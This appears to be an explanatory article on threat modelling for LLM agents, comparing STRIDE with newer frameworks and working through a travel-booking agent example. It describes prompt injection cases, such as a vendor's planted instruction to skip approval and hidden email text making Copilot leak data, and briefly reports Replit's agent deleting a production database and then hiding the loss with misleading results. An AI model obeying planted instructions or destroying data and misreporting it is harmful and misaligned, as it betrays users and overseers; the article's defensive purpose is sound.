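# Threat modelling for LLM agents: impersonation, data leakage and runaway execution

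## What threat modelling is and what an LLM agent consists of

Threat modelling means listing what can go wrong in a system, and what to do about it, before an attack or accident happens. It was first developed for ordinary software such as operating systems, databases and websites. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses an action, such as looking up a price or making a payment, and receives the result before choosing the next one. Security teams now apply threat modelling to LLM agents, with some adjustment.

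A hypothetical case from *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a threat modelling guide by the security firm Bishop Fox, shows why threat modelling is useful. A company sets up an agent to book travel, and an employee asks it for the cheapest flights between San Francisco and San Jose, 20 to 24 January, for John Smith. The agent can reach the airlines' booking services, the company's approval system, employees' travel profiles and a list of preferred vendors. Even without a bug in the booking code, several things could go wrong. A vendor's reply could contain an instruction to skip the approval step. The agent, looking for a better price, could send the vendor personal details about Smith that should never have left the company. Even without an attack, it could book the right dates in the wrong year because next year's seats are cheaper.

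### The four questions

Threat modelling consists of answering four questions about a system. Adam Shostack first set them out in a textbook, according to Tufts University, and in 2020 he and other specialists built a joint statement, the Threat Modeling Manifesto, around them. Its section *What is threat modeling?* begins with "What are we working on?", which calls for a description of the system. For the booking agent, that means describing which services it can reach and with whose permissions. The second question, "What can go wrong?", produces the list of threats, and the third, "What are we going to do about it?", requires a decision on each threat. The last is "Did we do a good enough job?", and a team that takes it seriously will return to the first question more than once, because the system keeps changing.

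Microsoft was already working in much the same way before the manifesto. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) described four steps: draw the system, enumerate threats, mitigate them and validate the result. The options for mitigation, in order of preference, were to redesign the feature to remove the threat, use a standard defence such as an access control list, cautiously invent a defence, or accept the risk in line with company policy. Validation included checking that the final diagram matched the final code.

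The method had to work for people who were not security experts. Shostack guessed that most of the engineers using it had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. Telling them to "think like an attacker" did not help, and he compared it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approach was the right one, he claimed only that it was useful for the problems his teams had met. The method had roughly that much support when people started to apply it to agents.

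### STRIDE

STRIDE is a common aid for answering "What can go wrong?" It lists six threat types, whose initials spell the name. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) drew it up in *The threats to our products* for Microsoft's product teams to use during design. Their article appeared in an internal journal on 1 April 1999 and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for more than a decade. Inside the company, it gave people a more structured approach than brainstorming. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, matched each threat type to the security property it violates. The examples here come from his chart and the 1999 article.

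| Threat type | Meaning | Property it violates | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | Authentication | A web page copies the system's log-on screen and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without the right to do so | Integrity | An intruder alters a packet as it crosses the network |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | A user denies sending a message that carries no signature |
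| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | Confidentiality | A file system gives a new file disk blocks that still hold another file's contents |
| Denial of service | Making a system slow or unusable | Availability | One process takes all the processor time |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining abilities without authorisation | Authorisation | A remote internet user runs commands on a server |

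Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could harm the system's resources. A vulnerability was the weakness that let it happen, and an attack was something an intruder did on purpose. The wrong-year booking therefore belongs in a threat model as much as the vendor's planted sentence does, even though it was an accident. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also requires threat models for AI to cover failures that nobody intended.

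The types overlap, since someone who poses as a valid user can then read that user's files. Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished them by method, using "disclosure" for cases where the intruder gets the information directly, without first posing as someone else.

Two entries in the 1999 article resemble failures seen in LLM agents. The first common feature it lists for denial of service is processor time lost to infinite or very long loops. Under information disclosure, it describes a client program that reads data from several locations and mishandles it, making information from one location available to another. Kohnfelder and Garg also conceded that denial of service was among the hardest threats to address, and that teams could often reasonably leave it unaddressed if they identified each case and gave a reason. That may be harder to accept for a team that pays for every call to a language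 model.

### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A checklist needs something to run over. Microsoft's teams used the data-flow diagram, a drawing of a system's users, processes and data stores and of the data that passes between them. It has four kinds of element:

- An external entity, which is anything outside the team's control. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements*, a training page, gives users and third-party services as examples.
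- A process, meaning running code.
- A data store, such as a file or a database.
- A data flow, the arrow that shows information moving between the other elements.

Over these the teams drew dotted lines to mark trust boundaries, which Shostack described as places where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. A typical diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, and most of the complexity came from the boundaries and the detail needed to explain what happens when something crosses one.

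Once the diagram is drawn, the team checks each element for the STRIDE threats that tend to affect elements of that kind, a method Microsoft called "STRIDE per element". If a data store holds logs, for instance, the team asks whether somebody could delete entries and then deny what they did. Shostack's reasons for choosing this type of diagram were that engineers understand it easily and that many software attacks involve data moving through the system. The list of threats per element reflected the flaws for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

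For the booking agent, the employee and the airline are external entities, the approval records are a data store, and a trust boundary runs between the company and the airline. The vendor's planted sentence crosses that boundary into the company, and Smith's personal details cross it on the way out. The agent itself is harder to place, and where it belongs depends on what happens inside it.

### One turn of an agent

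*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in enough detail to follow a single turn, which is everything between a user's message and the agent's reply. The model only reads and produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, does everything else.

1. The harness assembles the text that the model will read. In Codex this includes standing instructions, a description of every available tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, details of the local machine, any earlier conversation and the user's new message. Each message carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.
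2. The model reads all this and produces one of two things: a final answer or a request for a tool call. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it.
4. The harness appends the tool return, whatever the tool sent back, to the text from step 1 and calls the model again with the longer version.
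5. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and produces a message for the user.

Step 4 matters for a threat model because the tool's output joins the same text as the developer's instructions and the user's request. If the tool was a web search or an airline's booking service, a stranger may have written part of what the model reads next. Microsoft's guidance on AI risk therefore treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary, though an ordinary diagram would probably include it within a single circle.

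Under step 5, the loop ends when the model produces a certain kind of output, and the cycle itself doesn't fix the number of rounds. Bolin noted that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

Permissions also differ between tools. Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can touch, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Two tools that look alike in the model's tool list can therefore be on opposite sides of a trust boundary.

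### Context windows, sessions and memory

The context window is all the text that a model reads in one call: instructions, conversation, retrieved memory and tool returns. Engineers also use the term for the maximum size of that text, measured in tokens, the small units into which a model's input is split. Bolin used it in this second sense. The model's output also counts towards the limit. When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

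Codex resends the whole conversation with each call, so the service that runs the model does not need to store anything between calls. The harness provides the continuity that a user notices. A session is one bounded run or conversation of an agent, with its own temporary context.

Memory is information that an agent stores for use in later sessions. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, distinguishes short-term memory, which belongs to a session, from long-term memory, which persists in external storage. "Memory" on its own here means the long-term kind. The booking agent might store a note that Smith prefers an aisle seat. The note takes effect only when the harness puts it back into a context window, perhaps weeks later. By then, the model may have little evidence of who wrote it or who was meant to see it.

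### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent acts as the client, and the tool sits behind a server. With its release of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. That release also removed sessions from the protocol, though agents still have their own. Each request now stands alone, and a server that needs to keep track of something across calls issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument. The protocol's developers found that this worked better than state hidden in the connection, since the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. It also puts the handle in the context window, beside whatever the other tools have returned.

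The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, connects agents to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and its first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a travel-planning agent that hands work to separate flight, hotel and activity agents. When those agents delegate in turn, they form a delegation chain.

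Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, pointed out that the delegating side receives the other agent's card, a task identifier and reports on the task's state, but cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. In practice, one agent often uses both protocols, taking a task over A2A and calling its tools over MCP. Someone drawing the diagram can then see the A2A connection but has to guess at everything behind it.

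### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The vendor's line about skipping approval is an example. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a web form runs as a database command. Developers can properly prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no such separation, which is why the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions from certain places, or mark outside text as data, and the NCSC counts both as active lines of research.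 But these measures add a distinction that the technology does not have built in, and the agency thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

The NCSC prefers to compare it with the confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The idea long predates language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, recalled a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler could also write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe an attack in which a user names the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The access check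 works correctly, but the compiler has authority from both the system and the user, and it uses the system's when it should use the user's.

Kohnfelder and Garg also listed this failure, under elevation of privilege, as a server that performs privileged operations for a client without first taking on the client's more limited identity. (Windows programmers call that safeguard "impersonation", which is confusing because, for agents, the word means acting under an identity that is not one's own.) OWASP's example for agents is an attacker who gets an agent to run database queries that the attacker could not run directly. Hardy's compiler could be fixed by tying each permission to the request it came with. The Record, reporting on the NCSC's advice, noted that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models. The NCSC calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", and the remaining defence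 is to limit what it can do.

### Three agent failures in STRIDE's terms

Impersonation, in which an agent accepts or presents a false identity, corresponds to spoofing. An agent that acts on a message because it bears a manager's name makes the same mistake as a user who types a password into a fake log-on screen. Leakage, in which information crosses from one session, user or tool to another, is information disclosure and resembles the 1999 example of data straying between locations. Runaway execution, in which no effective limit stops repeated model calls, tool calls or delegation, falls under denial of service, where Kohnfelder and Garg had already placed the endless loop.

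STRIDE is an imperfect fit for LLM agents. OWASP holds that it must be expanded or mapped to cover AI, and newer frameworks made for agents try to do that. One problem is that a data flow diagram uses different shapes for processes, data stores, data flows and actors, but an agent, as Bishop Fox observed, is all four at once.

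## How STRIDE and newer frameworks classify threats to agents

An agent fits every kind of element in a data-flow diagram, so STRIDE per element lists every type of threat for it, which is little help in deciding where to look. Security specialists have tried three remedies. Some keep STRIDE and widen its six types or add new ones. Some split the agent into layers and look for threats in each. Others have written catalogues of threats that a team can go through one at a time.

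The choice of framework matters in practice because frameworks classify impersonation, leakage and runaway execution differently, and some have no category for one of them. Teams also tend to pick countermeasures from those the framework lists beside the threat.

### Extending STRIDE

The smallest change to STRIDE is to keep its six categories and broaden their definitions. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for assessing generative AI, expands tampering to include contaminating training data and redefines elevation of privilege as jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The analyst maps the data flows from input to output and marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" along the way. At each boundary, the analyst checks for each of the reinterpreted threats, then draws attack trees (diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps) and uses risk scores to choose mitigations.

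A team that already knows STRIDE can start classifying threats to agents right away, but jailbreaking stretches the original meaning of "elevation of privilege" quite far. When an intruder gains administrator rights on a server, the server's access records may show the new permissions. A jailbroken model has stopped refusing requests, but its permissions are unchanged, so the access records look normal.

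*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", which covers prompt injection, unsafe tool calls, misuse of the agent's memory or context window, and interference with its reasoning. ASTRIDE is also software that automates threat modelling. Several vision-language models, which read images as well as text, each list the threats they find in a diagram of the system, and another language model combines the lists.

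Bandara and colleagues trained the vision models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams with the threats already labelled. Before training, one model found only a prompt injection threat in a sample system. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and an unsafe tool call. A second model improved similarly. They concluded that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but their evidence consists of sample outputs like these and training curves that they acknowledge show signs of overfitting. They didn't count how many threats an analyst using plain STRIDE would have found in the same diagrams. All the threats they describe from the samples belong to the new category, so the samples provide little evidence of how well the software finds spoofing or denial of service.

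The A category also overlaps with STRIDE's six types, because they describe what happens to the system while A describes how the attacker got in. If a vendor's planted instruction makes the booking agent send out John Smith's personal details, that is both prompt injection and information disclosure. Recording it under both is probably sensible, but then the team can no longer get a total by adding up the threats in each category.

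STRIDE+LM adds two categories to STRIDE's original six. Novack (2025) proposed it in *Agentic AI Security*, which appeared on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes security guidance. Novack works for a vendor, Aiceberg, and the mapping is his own, not the CSA's. The L stands for "Lack of Accountability", which covers actions that nobody clearly owns. The M stands for "Misunderstanding", which covers bad judgements a model makes because it lacks context or because somebody has interfered with it. The flight booked for the wrong year is a misunderstanding in this sense, and it does not fit easily into any of the original six categories. Lack of accountability is closer to an existing category, repudiation, but the two differ because a signed log can prove which agent made a payment and still leave open which person has to answer for it.

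Novack reviewed 25 threats from two OWASP lists, one for language-model applications and one for agents, and judged that 7 could fall into the new categories, leaving 18 for the old ones. He also sorted the threats by the controls they need. Familiar problems such as data leakage, denial of service and unauthorised access mostly needed controls that organisations already have, provided they apply them consistently. Prompt injection, tool misuse and the manipulation of an agent's goals needed new ones. This is one specialist's classification. He puts explainability at the centre of governing agents, and he also helps Aiceberg's customers build it into their systems.

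### MAESTRO's seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) makes the fullest case on the CSA's site that STRIDE is too narrow. Huang, a co-chair of the CSA's AI safety working groups, considers STRIDE easy to use and a good starting point, but says it doesn't cover attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to fool a model. He also thinks it struggles with systems that make their own decisions and doesn't explicitly consider interactions between agents, such as agents in a market secretly coordinating to manipulate prices. He makes similar criticisms of five other established methods.

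His alternative is MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers, each with its own list of threats:

1. Foundation models, meaning the language model or other AI model at the core. An attacker might copy it by sending many queries, or plant a hidden trigger in it.
2. Data operations, which include databases and the documents that the agent retrieves. An attacker might alter them.
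3. Agent frameworks, the toolkits from which developers build agents. A software library in the toolkit might contain malicious code.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, the machines and cloud services on which everything runs. An intruder might use them to mine cryptocurrency.
5. Evaluation and observability, which covers testing and monitoring. Logs and dashboards might expose sensitive data.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers. Huang assumes that AI agents also do security work, and that an attacker might corrupt the data they rely on.
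7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, businesses and one another. A malicious agent might pose as a legitimate one, or somebody might tamper with the registry that lists them.

The analyst first assigns the parts of the system to layers and describes each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions. The analyst then adapts each layer's threat list to the system and looks for threats that cross layers. Finally, the analyst rates every threat by likelihood and impact, plans mitigations for the worst, and keeps monitoring once the mitigations are in place.

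The method's main advantage over a long checklist is that it looks across layers. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent, then puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2). The model (layer 1) learns from that data at its next update. Separate teams often look after the machines, the data and the model, and each might see only its own part of the attack.

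The layers leave a gap for LLM agents because the context window does not belong to any of them. Retrieved documents come from layer 2, the toolkit in layer 3 combines them with the rest of the context, and the model in layer 1 processes the result. Huang lists goal manipulation and tool misuse in layer 7, but none of his seven lists names prompt injection. He names it only in a separate catalogue of agent designs, as a threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of inputs.

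*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network, makes the related criticism that the older methods cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. MAESTRO's cross-layer step directs the analyst to look for such a path, but the analyst still has to find it.

### Catalogues of threats

OWASP decided not to follow any single methodology in its guide to agent threats, partly because methodologies can put off newcomers who are trying to understand unfamiliar threats. It also wanted to write only about agents, and MAESTRO covers traditional machine learning and ordinary applications as well. OWASP still advises organisations to choose a methodology that suits them, and it recommends MAESTRO's additions for agents.

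What it offers in place of a methodology is a list of 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17 in version 1.1 of December 2025. An analyst reaches them through six questions about the agent:

- Does it work out its own steps? If so, the threats are manipulation of its goals (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) and actions that nobody can trace (T8).
- Does it rely on stored memory? An attacker may poison the memory (T1), or false information may feed on itself and spread (T5).
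- Does it use tools or outside systems? This is the largest group, with tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), unexpected code execution (T11), abuse of protocols such as MCP and A2A (T16) and compromised suppliers (T17).
- Does it depend on authentication? Then impersonation (T9) is a threat.
- Does it need people to take part? Attackers may overwhelm human reviewers (T10) or manipulate users through the agent (T15).
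- Does it work with other agents? The threats here are false messages between agents (T12), rogue agents (T13) and people who exploit the trust between agents (T14).

OWASP (2025) developed a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with more than 100 specialists and released it on 9 December 2025. Its entries, ASI01 to ASI10, are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. In their announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explained that the project designed the entries in response to incidents. In one of these, EchoLeak, hidden text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data. They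 name an incident for six of the ten entries. The four without one include identity abuse, communication between agents and cascading failures, which are the entries nearest to impersonation and runaway execution.

*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) proposed a smaller catalogue, the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), which groups nine threats into five domains. The first domain, the agent's "cognitive architecture", covers hijacked reasoning and corrupted goals. Memory poisoning has its own domain because its effects persist. Operational execution covers unauthorised actions and the exhaustion of computing resources. Trust boundary violations include false identities and agents that mislead their users. The last domain, governance circumvention, covers swamping human reviewers with trivial alerts and hiding who did what.

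Narajala and Narayan also rated each threat. They considered identity spoofing highly likely, critical in impact and hard to detect, and resource exhaustion just as likely but medium in impact and easy to detect. A panel of seven security researchers and AI practitioners reviewed the list. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that the framework is mainly theoretical and still needs to be tested against working agents, so the ratings are best read as informed guesses.

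ATFAA labels its threats T1 to T9, which are easy to confuse with the labels in OWASP's list. T6 is goal manipulation in OWASP's list but impersonation in ATFAA, while T9 is impersonation in OWASP's list but evasion of oversight in ATFAA. A security report that mentions "T6" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the catalogue.

### Privacy and observed attacks

LINDDUN is a threat modelling method for privacy. Huang lists its seven threat types as linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Several of these can occur without an intruder. For example, a booking agent that keeps an employee's flights, hotels and seat preferences may let the employer link those records and infer something about the employee's private life, even if everyone who views them has permission. A team that used only STRIDE could easily miss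 this linkability threat.

LINDDUN lists non-repudiation as a threat, although in STRIDE it is a property to protect. A complete, signed log helps a company prove what its agent did, but it may also record things that the agent's users would rather be able to deny. Narajala and Narayan recommend tamper-resistant logs, protected as strongly as the most sensitive data the agent can reach, which partly resolves the conflict. Huang considers LINDDUN essential for agents that handle personal data but thinks that a team must pair it with another method, since it does not cover threats such as denial of service.

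MITRE ATLAS is a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE and based on real attacks and demonstrations. Once a team suspects that a threat applies, ATLAS can help it see how an attacker would proceed. Narajala and Narayan criticised ATLAS in 2025 for focusing heavily on attacks on machine-learning models and not covering agents adequately. MITRE keeps adding to the collection, so this criticism may be out of date. Even with these additions, ATLAS will be of limited use against an agent that gets stuck in a loop by accident, because it records attackers' techniques.

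### Where the three failures go

The table shows where each framework puts the three failures, or the nearest entry if none matches exactly.

| Framework | Impersonation | Leakage between sessions, users or tools | Runaway execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Spoofing | Information disclosure | Denial of service |
| ASTRIDE | Spoofing, plus A if prompt injection is the cause | Information disclosure, plus A if the attacker misuses memory or context | Denial of service |
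| STRIDE+LM | Spoofing | Information disclosure | Denial of service, or misunderstanding if the model misjudges when to stop |
| MAESTRO | Layer 7, agent impersonation and identity attacks | Data leakage across layers; leakage through logs in layer 5 | Denial of service in layers 2 to 5 |
| OWASP T list | T9 | No separate entry; nearest is T1, memory poisoning | T4, but the "reflection loop trap" is under T6 |
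| OWASP agentic Top 10 | ASI03 and ASI07 | No separate entry; nearest is ASI06, memory and context poisoning | No separate entry; nearest are ASI02 and ASI08 |
| ATFAA | T6 | No separate entry; nearest is T3, memory poisoning | T5 |
| LINDDUN | No entry | Disclosure of information | No entry |

Every security framework in the table covers impersonation, but they define it differently. In OWASP's first scenario under T9, an attacker plants text that leads an agent to send malicious emails on behalf of a legitimate user. The agent and the account are both genuine, and only the impression that the user wanted the emails sent is false. In STRIDE's terms, this is at least as much elevation of privilege as spoofing, because the agent acts as a confused deputy. The Top 10 divides impersonation by method. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, puts impersonation through stored credentials or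 inherited roles under ASI03. His example for ASI07 is a fake agent that registers with a copy of another agent's description, so that other agents send it their messages. This division is useful because short-lived, narrow credentials help against the first kind, while the second requires a way for agents to check who sent a message.

Neither OWASP list has a separate entry for leakage, and nor does ATFAA. OWASP's guide partly explains this by saying that it leaves general threats to OWASP's other publications. The 2025 edition of the Top 10 for language-model applications does have an entry for sensitive information disclosure. But leakage between sessions often depends on memory and shared context, which are central to the agent guide, and the entries there are about poisoning. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry described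 the entry's core issue as an agent that takes in untrusted input and carries it forward. With leakage, the stored text may be true, and harmless in the session it came from. It does damage when it reaches somebody else, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions would not catch it.

The right countermeasure still appears, but under other threats. OWASP recommends session isolation against memory poisoning. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a vendor's version of the list with controls added, includes separating memory by user and session as a control for ASI06, and wiping an agent's state between tasks and users as a control for ASI03. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, another vendor's glossary entry, gives "cross-tenant vector bleed" as an example of ASI06, which would mean that one customer's stored data appears in another customer's searches. A team that implements everything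 in the list will therefore get some protection against leakage, but a team that addresses only the threats it considers relevant may get none if it decides that nobody is likely to poison its agent's memory.

Runaway execution is spread across more categories than impersonation or data leakage. OWASP puts resource overload under T4, noting that agents can start tasks themselves and trigger further processes, so that resource use grows exponentially. But it lists the "reflection loop trap", in which an attacker gets an agent to analyse its own work endlessly, as a scenario under T6 (goal manipulation). It also includes floods of tasks under T13 (rogue agents) and T14 (attacks on groups of agents).

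This affects the defence. For T4, OWASP recommends quotas and limits on how often an agent can request work. For T6, it recommends checks on the agent's plans, limits on its reflection and a second model that watches for changes in its goals. A team that followed only the T6 advice could end up relying on the second model to notice that the agent is stuck in a loop, when a fixed quota would stop the loop even if the second model missed it. The T4 advice also includes adaptive scaling, which adds computing capacity as demand rises. That helps a website with a sudden surge of visitors, but an agent in a loop would use the extra capacity and add to the bill.

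The agentic Top 10 has no entry named for resource exhaustion, and vendors who use the list have put it in different places. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* links resource overload, including loops and runaway use of outside services, to tool misuse. Pillar Security's *Runaway Agent / Reasoning Loop DoS* puts the same failure under cascading failures, ASI08, where LatticeFlow AI also places it, with quotas, caps on progress and automatic cut-offs as controls. Both placements are defensible, because a loop of tool calls is a misuse of tools and it cascades if each agent starts several more. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications has a directly relevant entry, "Unbounded Consumption", so a team that uses both lists will find the threat.

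Most of these entries also assume an attacker. The scenarios in OWASP's guide begin with an attacker or a rogue agent, and MAESTRO's denial-of-service entries are about overloading or disrupting the system. Pillar Security, however, gives an example with no attacker, in which a badly configured chain of agents keeps creating more agents until it has used up the quota. The infinite loop that Kohnfelder and Garg described in 1999 is closer to this example than most of the newer entries.

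OWASP's two lists classify even some individual incidents differently, although the project announced version 1.1 of the T list as synchronised with the Top 10. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and then produced misleading results that hid the loss. The T list classifies this as a supply chain attack, while the Top 10 gives it as an example of a rogue agent. In another incident, an attacker slipped a destructive instruction into an update of Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q. The T list classifies this as a supply chain attack too, but the announcement of the Top 10 classifies it as tool misuse. Anyone who counts incidents by category to find the most common threats will therefore get a different answer from each list.

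### Is STRIDE too narrow?

The CSA argues that STRIDE has no categories for what is new about agents. STRIDE's defenders can reply that its six categories describe effects, which can stay the same even when the causes are new. For example, a data leak counts as information disclosure whether it was caused by a faulty file system or by a sentence planted in the agent's input.

ATFAA gives this reply some support. Narajala and Narayan set out to show that agents need a new kind of threat model, yet they gave each of their nine threats a STRIDE label and used all six types. They class hijacked reasoning, corrupted goals and poisoned memory as tampering, for example, and swamping the human reviewers as denial of service. Novack's count also supports the reply, since he needed his new categories for only 7 of 25 threats.

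But a label that fits a threat may not help an analyst find it. In Narajala and Narayan's example of hijacked reasoning, an attacker feeds contradictory financial criteria to a document-processing agent, which then approves transactions that break the company's rules. "Tampering" is a fair label once somebody has described the attack. An analyst who started with that word, however, would probably ask who can change the company's records without permission. This attacker might be allowed to submit documents, and no record changes until the agent acts. The catalogues are more likely to make the analyst think of such a case, because they name the cause. The wrong-year booking is harder still for STRIDE, which has no label for it.

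It is unclear how much the choice of framework matters in practice, because nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of how many real threats each one finds. Such a study would give similar teams the same agent, with flaws known to the organisers, and assign each team a different framework. It would then count the flaws found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Novack and ATFAA show how well threats fit into categories, Bandara and colleagues show sample outputs, and OWASP's lists are backed by real incidents and many reviewers. This evidence doesn't establish whether a team using MAESTRO would find more threats than a team using STRIDE that also spent an afternoon considering prompt injection.

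Until somebody runs the comparison, it is probably safest to record both an effect and a cause for each threat, as Narajala and Narayan do with their double labels. The effects can come from STRIDE and most of the causes from a catalogue. A team that uses OWASP's agent lists should add entries for private information that reaches the wrong session and for unintended loops.

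## A worked threat model of a travel-booking agent

Alice's employer gives her an LLM agent that books business trips for her and her colleague Bob. They can talk to it separately or together. It keeps notes in memory between sessions, can read and change both their calendars, and pays with Alice's company card. It delegates hotel searches to an agent that another company runs.

Alice and Bob are planning a trip to a conference in Lisbon. In a private chat with the assistant, Alice mentions that she has to be home by Thursday night because she has a hospital appointment on Friday. A few days later Bob asks the assistant, also in a private chat, whether they could both fly back on Friday, when seats are cheaper.

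This invented case is small enough to model from start to finish. The procedure combines STRIDE per element with Microsoft's guidance on AI systems.

### Step 1: List the assets

Microsoft advises teams to begin with assets, the things they need to protect, before considering attacks. Its general guide for software teams, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, includes both tangible assets, such as credit card data, and intangible ones, such as customer trust. For AI systems, Microsoft adds the integrity of instructions and of the agent's actions. It warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets, even though failures there do the most lasting damage.

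For Alice's assistant, the list could be:

- Money, which includes the company card and the bill for model calls.
- Private facts, such as Alice's appointment and the contents of both calendars.
- The integrity of instructions. Only the company and the two travellers, each within their own permissions, should decide what the assistant does.
- The integrity of actions. A booking should match what the traveller asked for.

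Microsoft also tells teams to set "never do" boundaries early, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. The team writes four:

1. The assistant never pays until Alice has approved the payee and the amount.
2. It never gives one traveller private information that the other shared in confidence.
3. It never sends travellers' details to a company that is not on an approved list.
4. It never works on a booking beyond a fixed limit of messages and money.

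The list omits the obvious rule that the assistant should never obey instructions from a hotel, because prompt injection has no complete fix and nobody can currently guarantee that it won't. Ordinary code can check the four rules on the list. Bishop Fox suggests similar rules for its own booking agent, such as a limit of $250 per flight. Writing the rules into the assistant's instructions would not be enough, since Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) states that prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary.

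### Step 2: Draw the system

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* calls for a map of the real system, including prompt construction, memory access, tool calls, outside data and the points where a person must approve an action. Drawing the agent as one circle would hide most of these, so the team splits the harness into two processes. Prompt assembly gathers the text that the model will read. The dispatcher acts on the model's output by making a tool call, messaging the hotel agent, saving a note to memory or replying to a traveller.

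| Element | Kind | Sends data to |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | External entity | Prompt assembly; dispatcher (approvals only) |
| Bob | External entity | Prompt assembly |
| Hotel agent | External entity | Dispatcher |
| Calendar service | External entity | Dispatcher |
| Payment service | External entity | Dispatcher |
| Administrator | External entity | Nothing |
| Prompt assembly | Process | Model, log |
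| Model | Process | Dispatcher |
| Dispatcher | Process | Alice, Bob, hotel agent, calendar service, payment service, prompt assembly, memory, log |
| Report program | Process | Administrator |
| Memory | Data store | Prompt assembly |
| Log | Data store | Report program |

Alice's approvals go straight to the dispatcher, so the model cannot invent one or misread it. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* gives the reason for bypassing the model: if the model decides when a person must review something, a planted instruction can stop it from requesting the review.

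*Threat Modeling*, an early Microsoft article on STRIDE by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives rules for checking a diagram. One is to look for data that goes in and never comes out. The first sketch had a log that nobody read, so the team added the administrator and a program that sends her a weekly report. Another rule lets the team merge similar elements if they share a trust boundary. Alice and Bob look similar, but they stay separate because they have different permissions.

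Trust boundaries run between the assistant and each outside party: the two travellers, the hotel agent, the payment service and the calendar service, which accepts invitations from strangers. Two more lie inside the assistant. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of agent software, places one where the software builds the prompt and another where it dispatches tool calls. Prompt injection is the danger at the prompt builder, while the dispatcher may carry out a harmful request.

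Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a trust boundary because trust assumptions "quietly accumulate" there as software retrieves, transforms and reuses text. Every flow across a trust boundary needs authentication, authorisation and validation, according to Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*. For a note retrieved from memory, authentication means knowing who wrote it, authorisation means checking that everyone in the current conversation may see it, and validation means checking its form.

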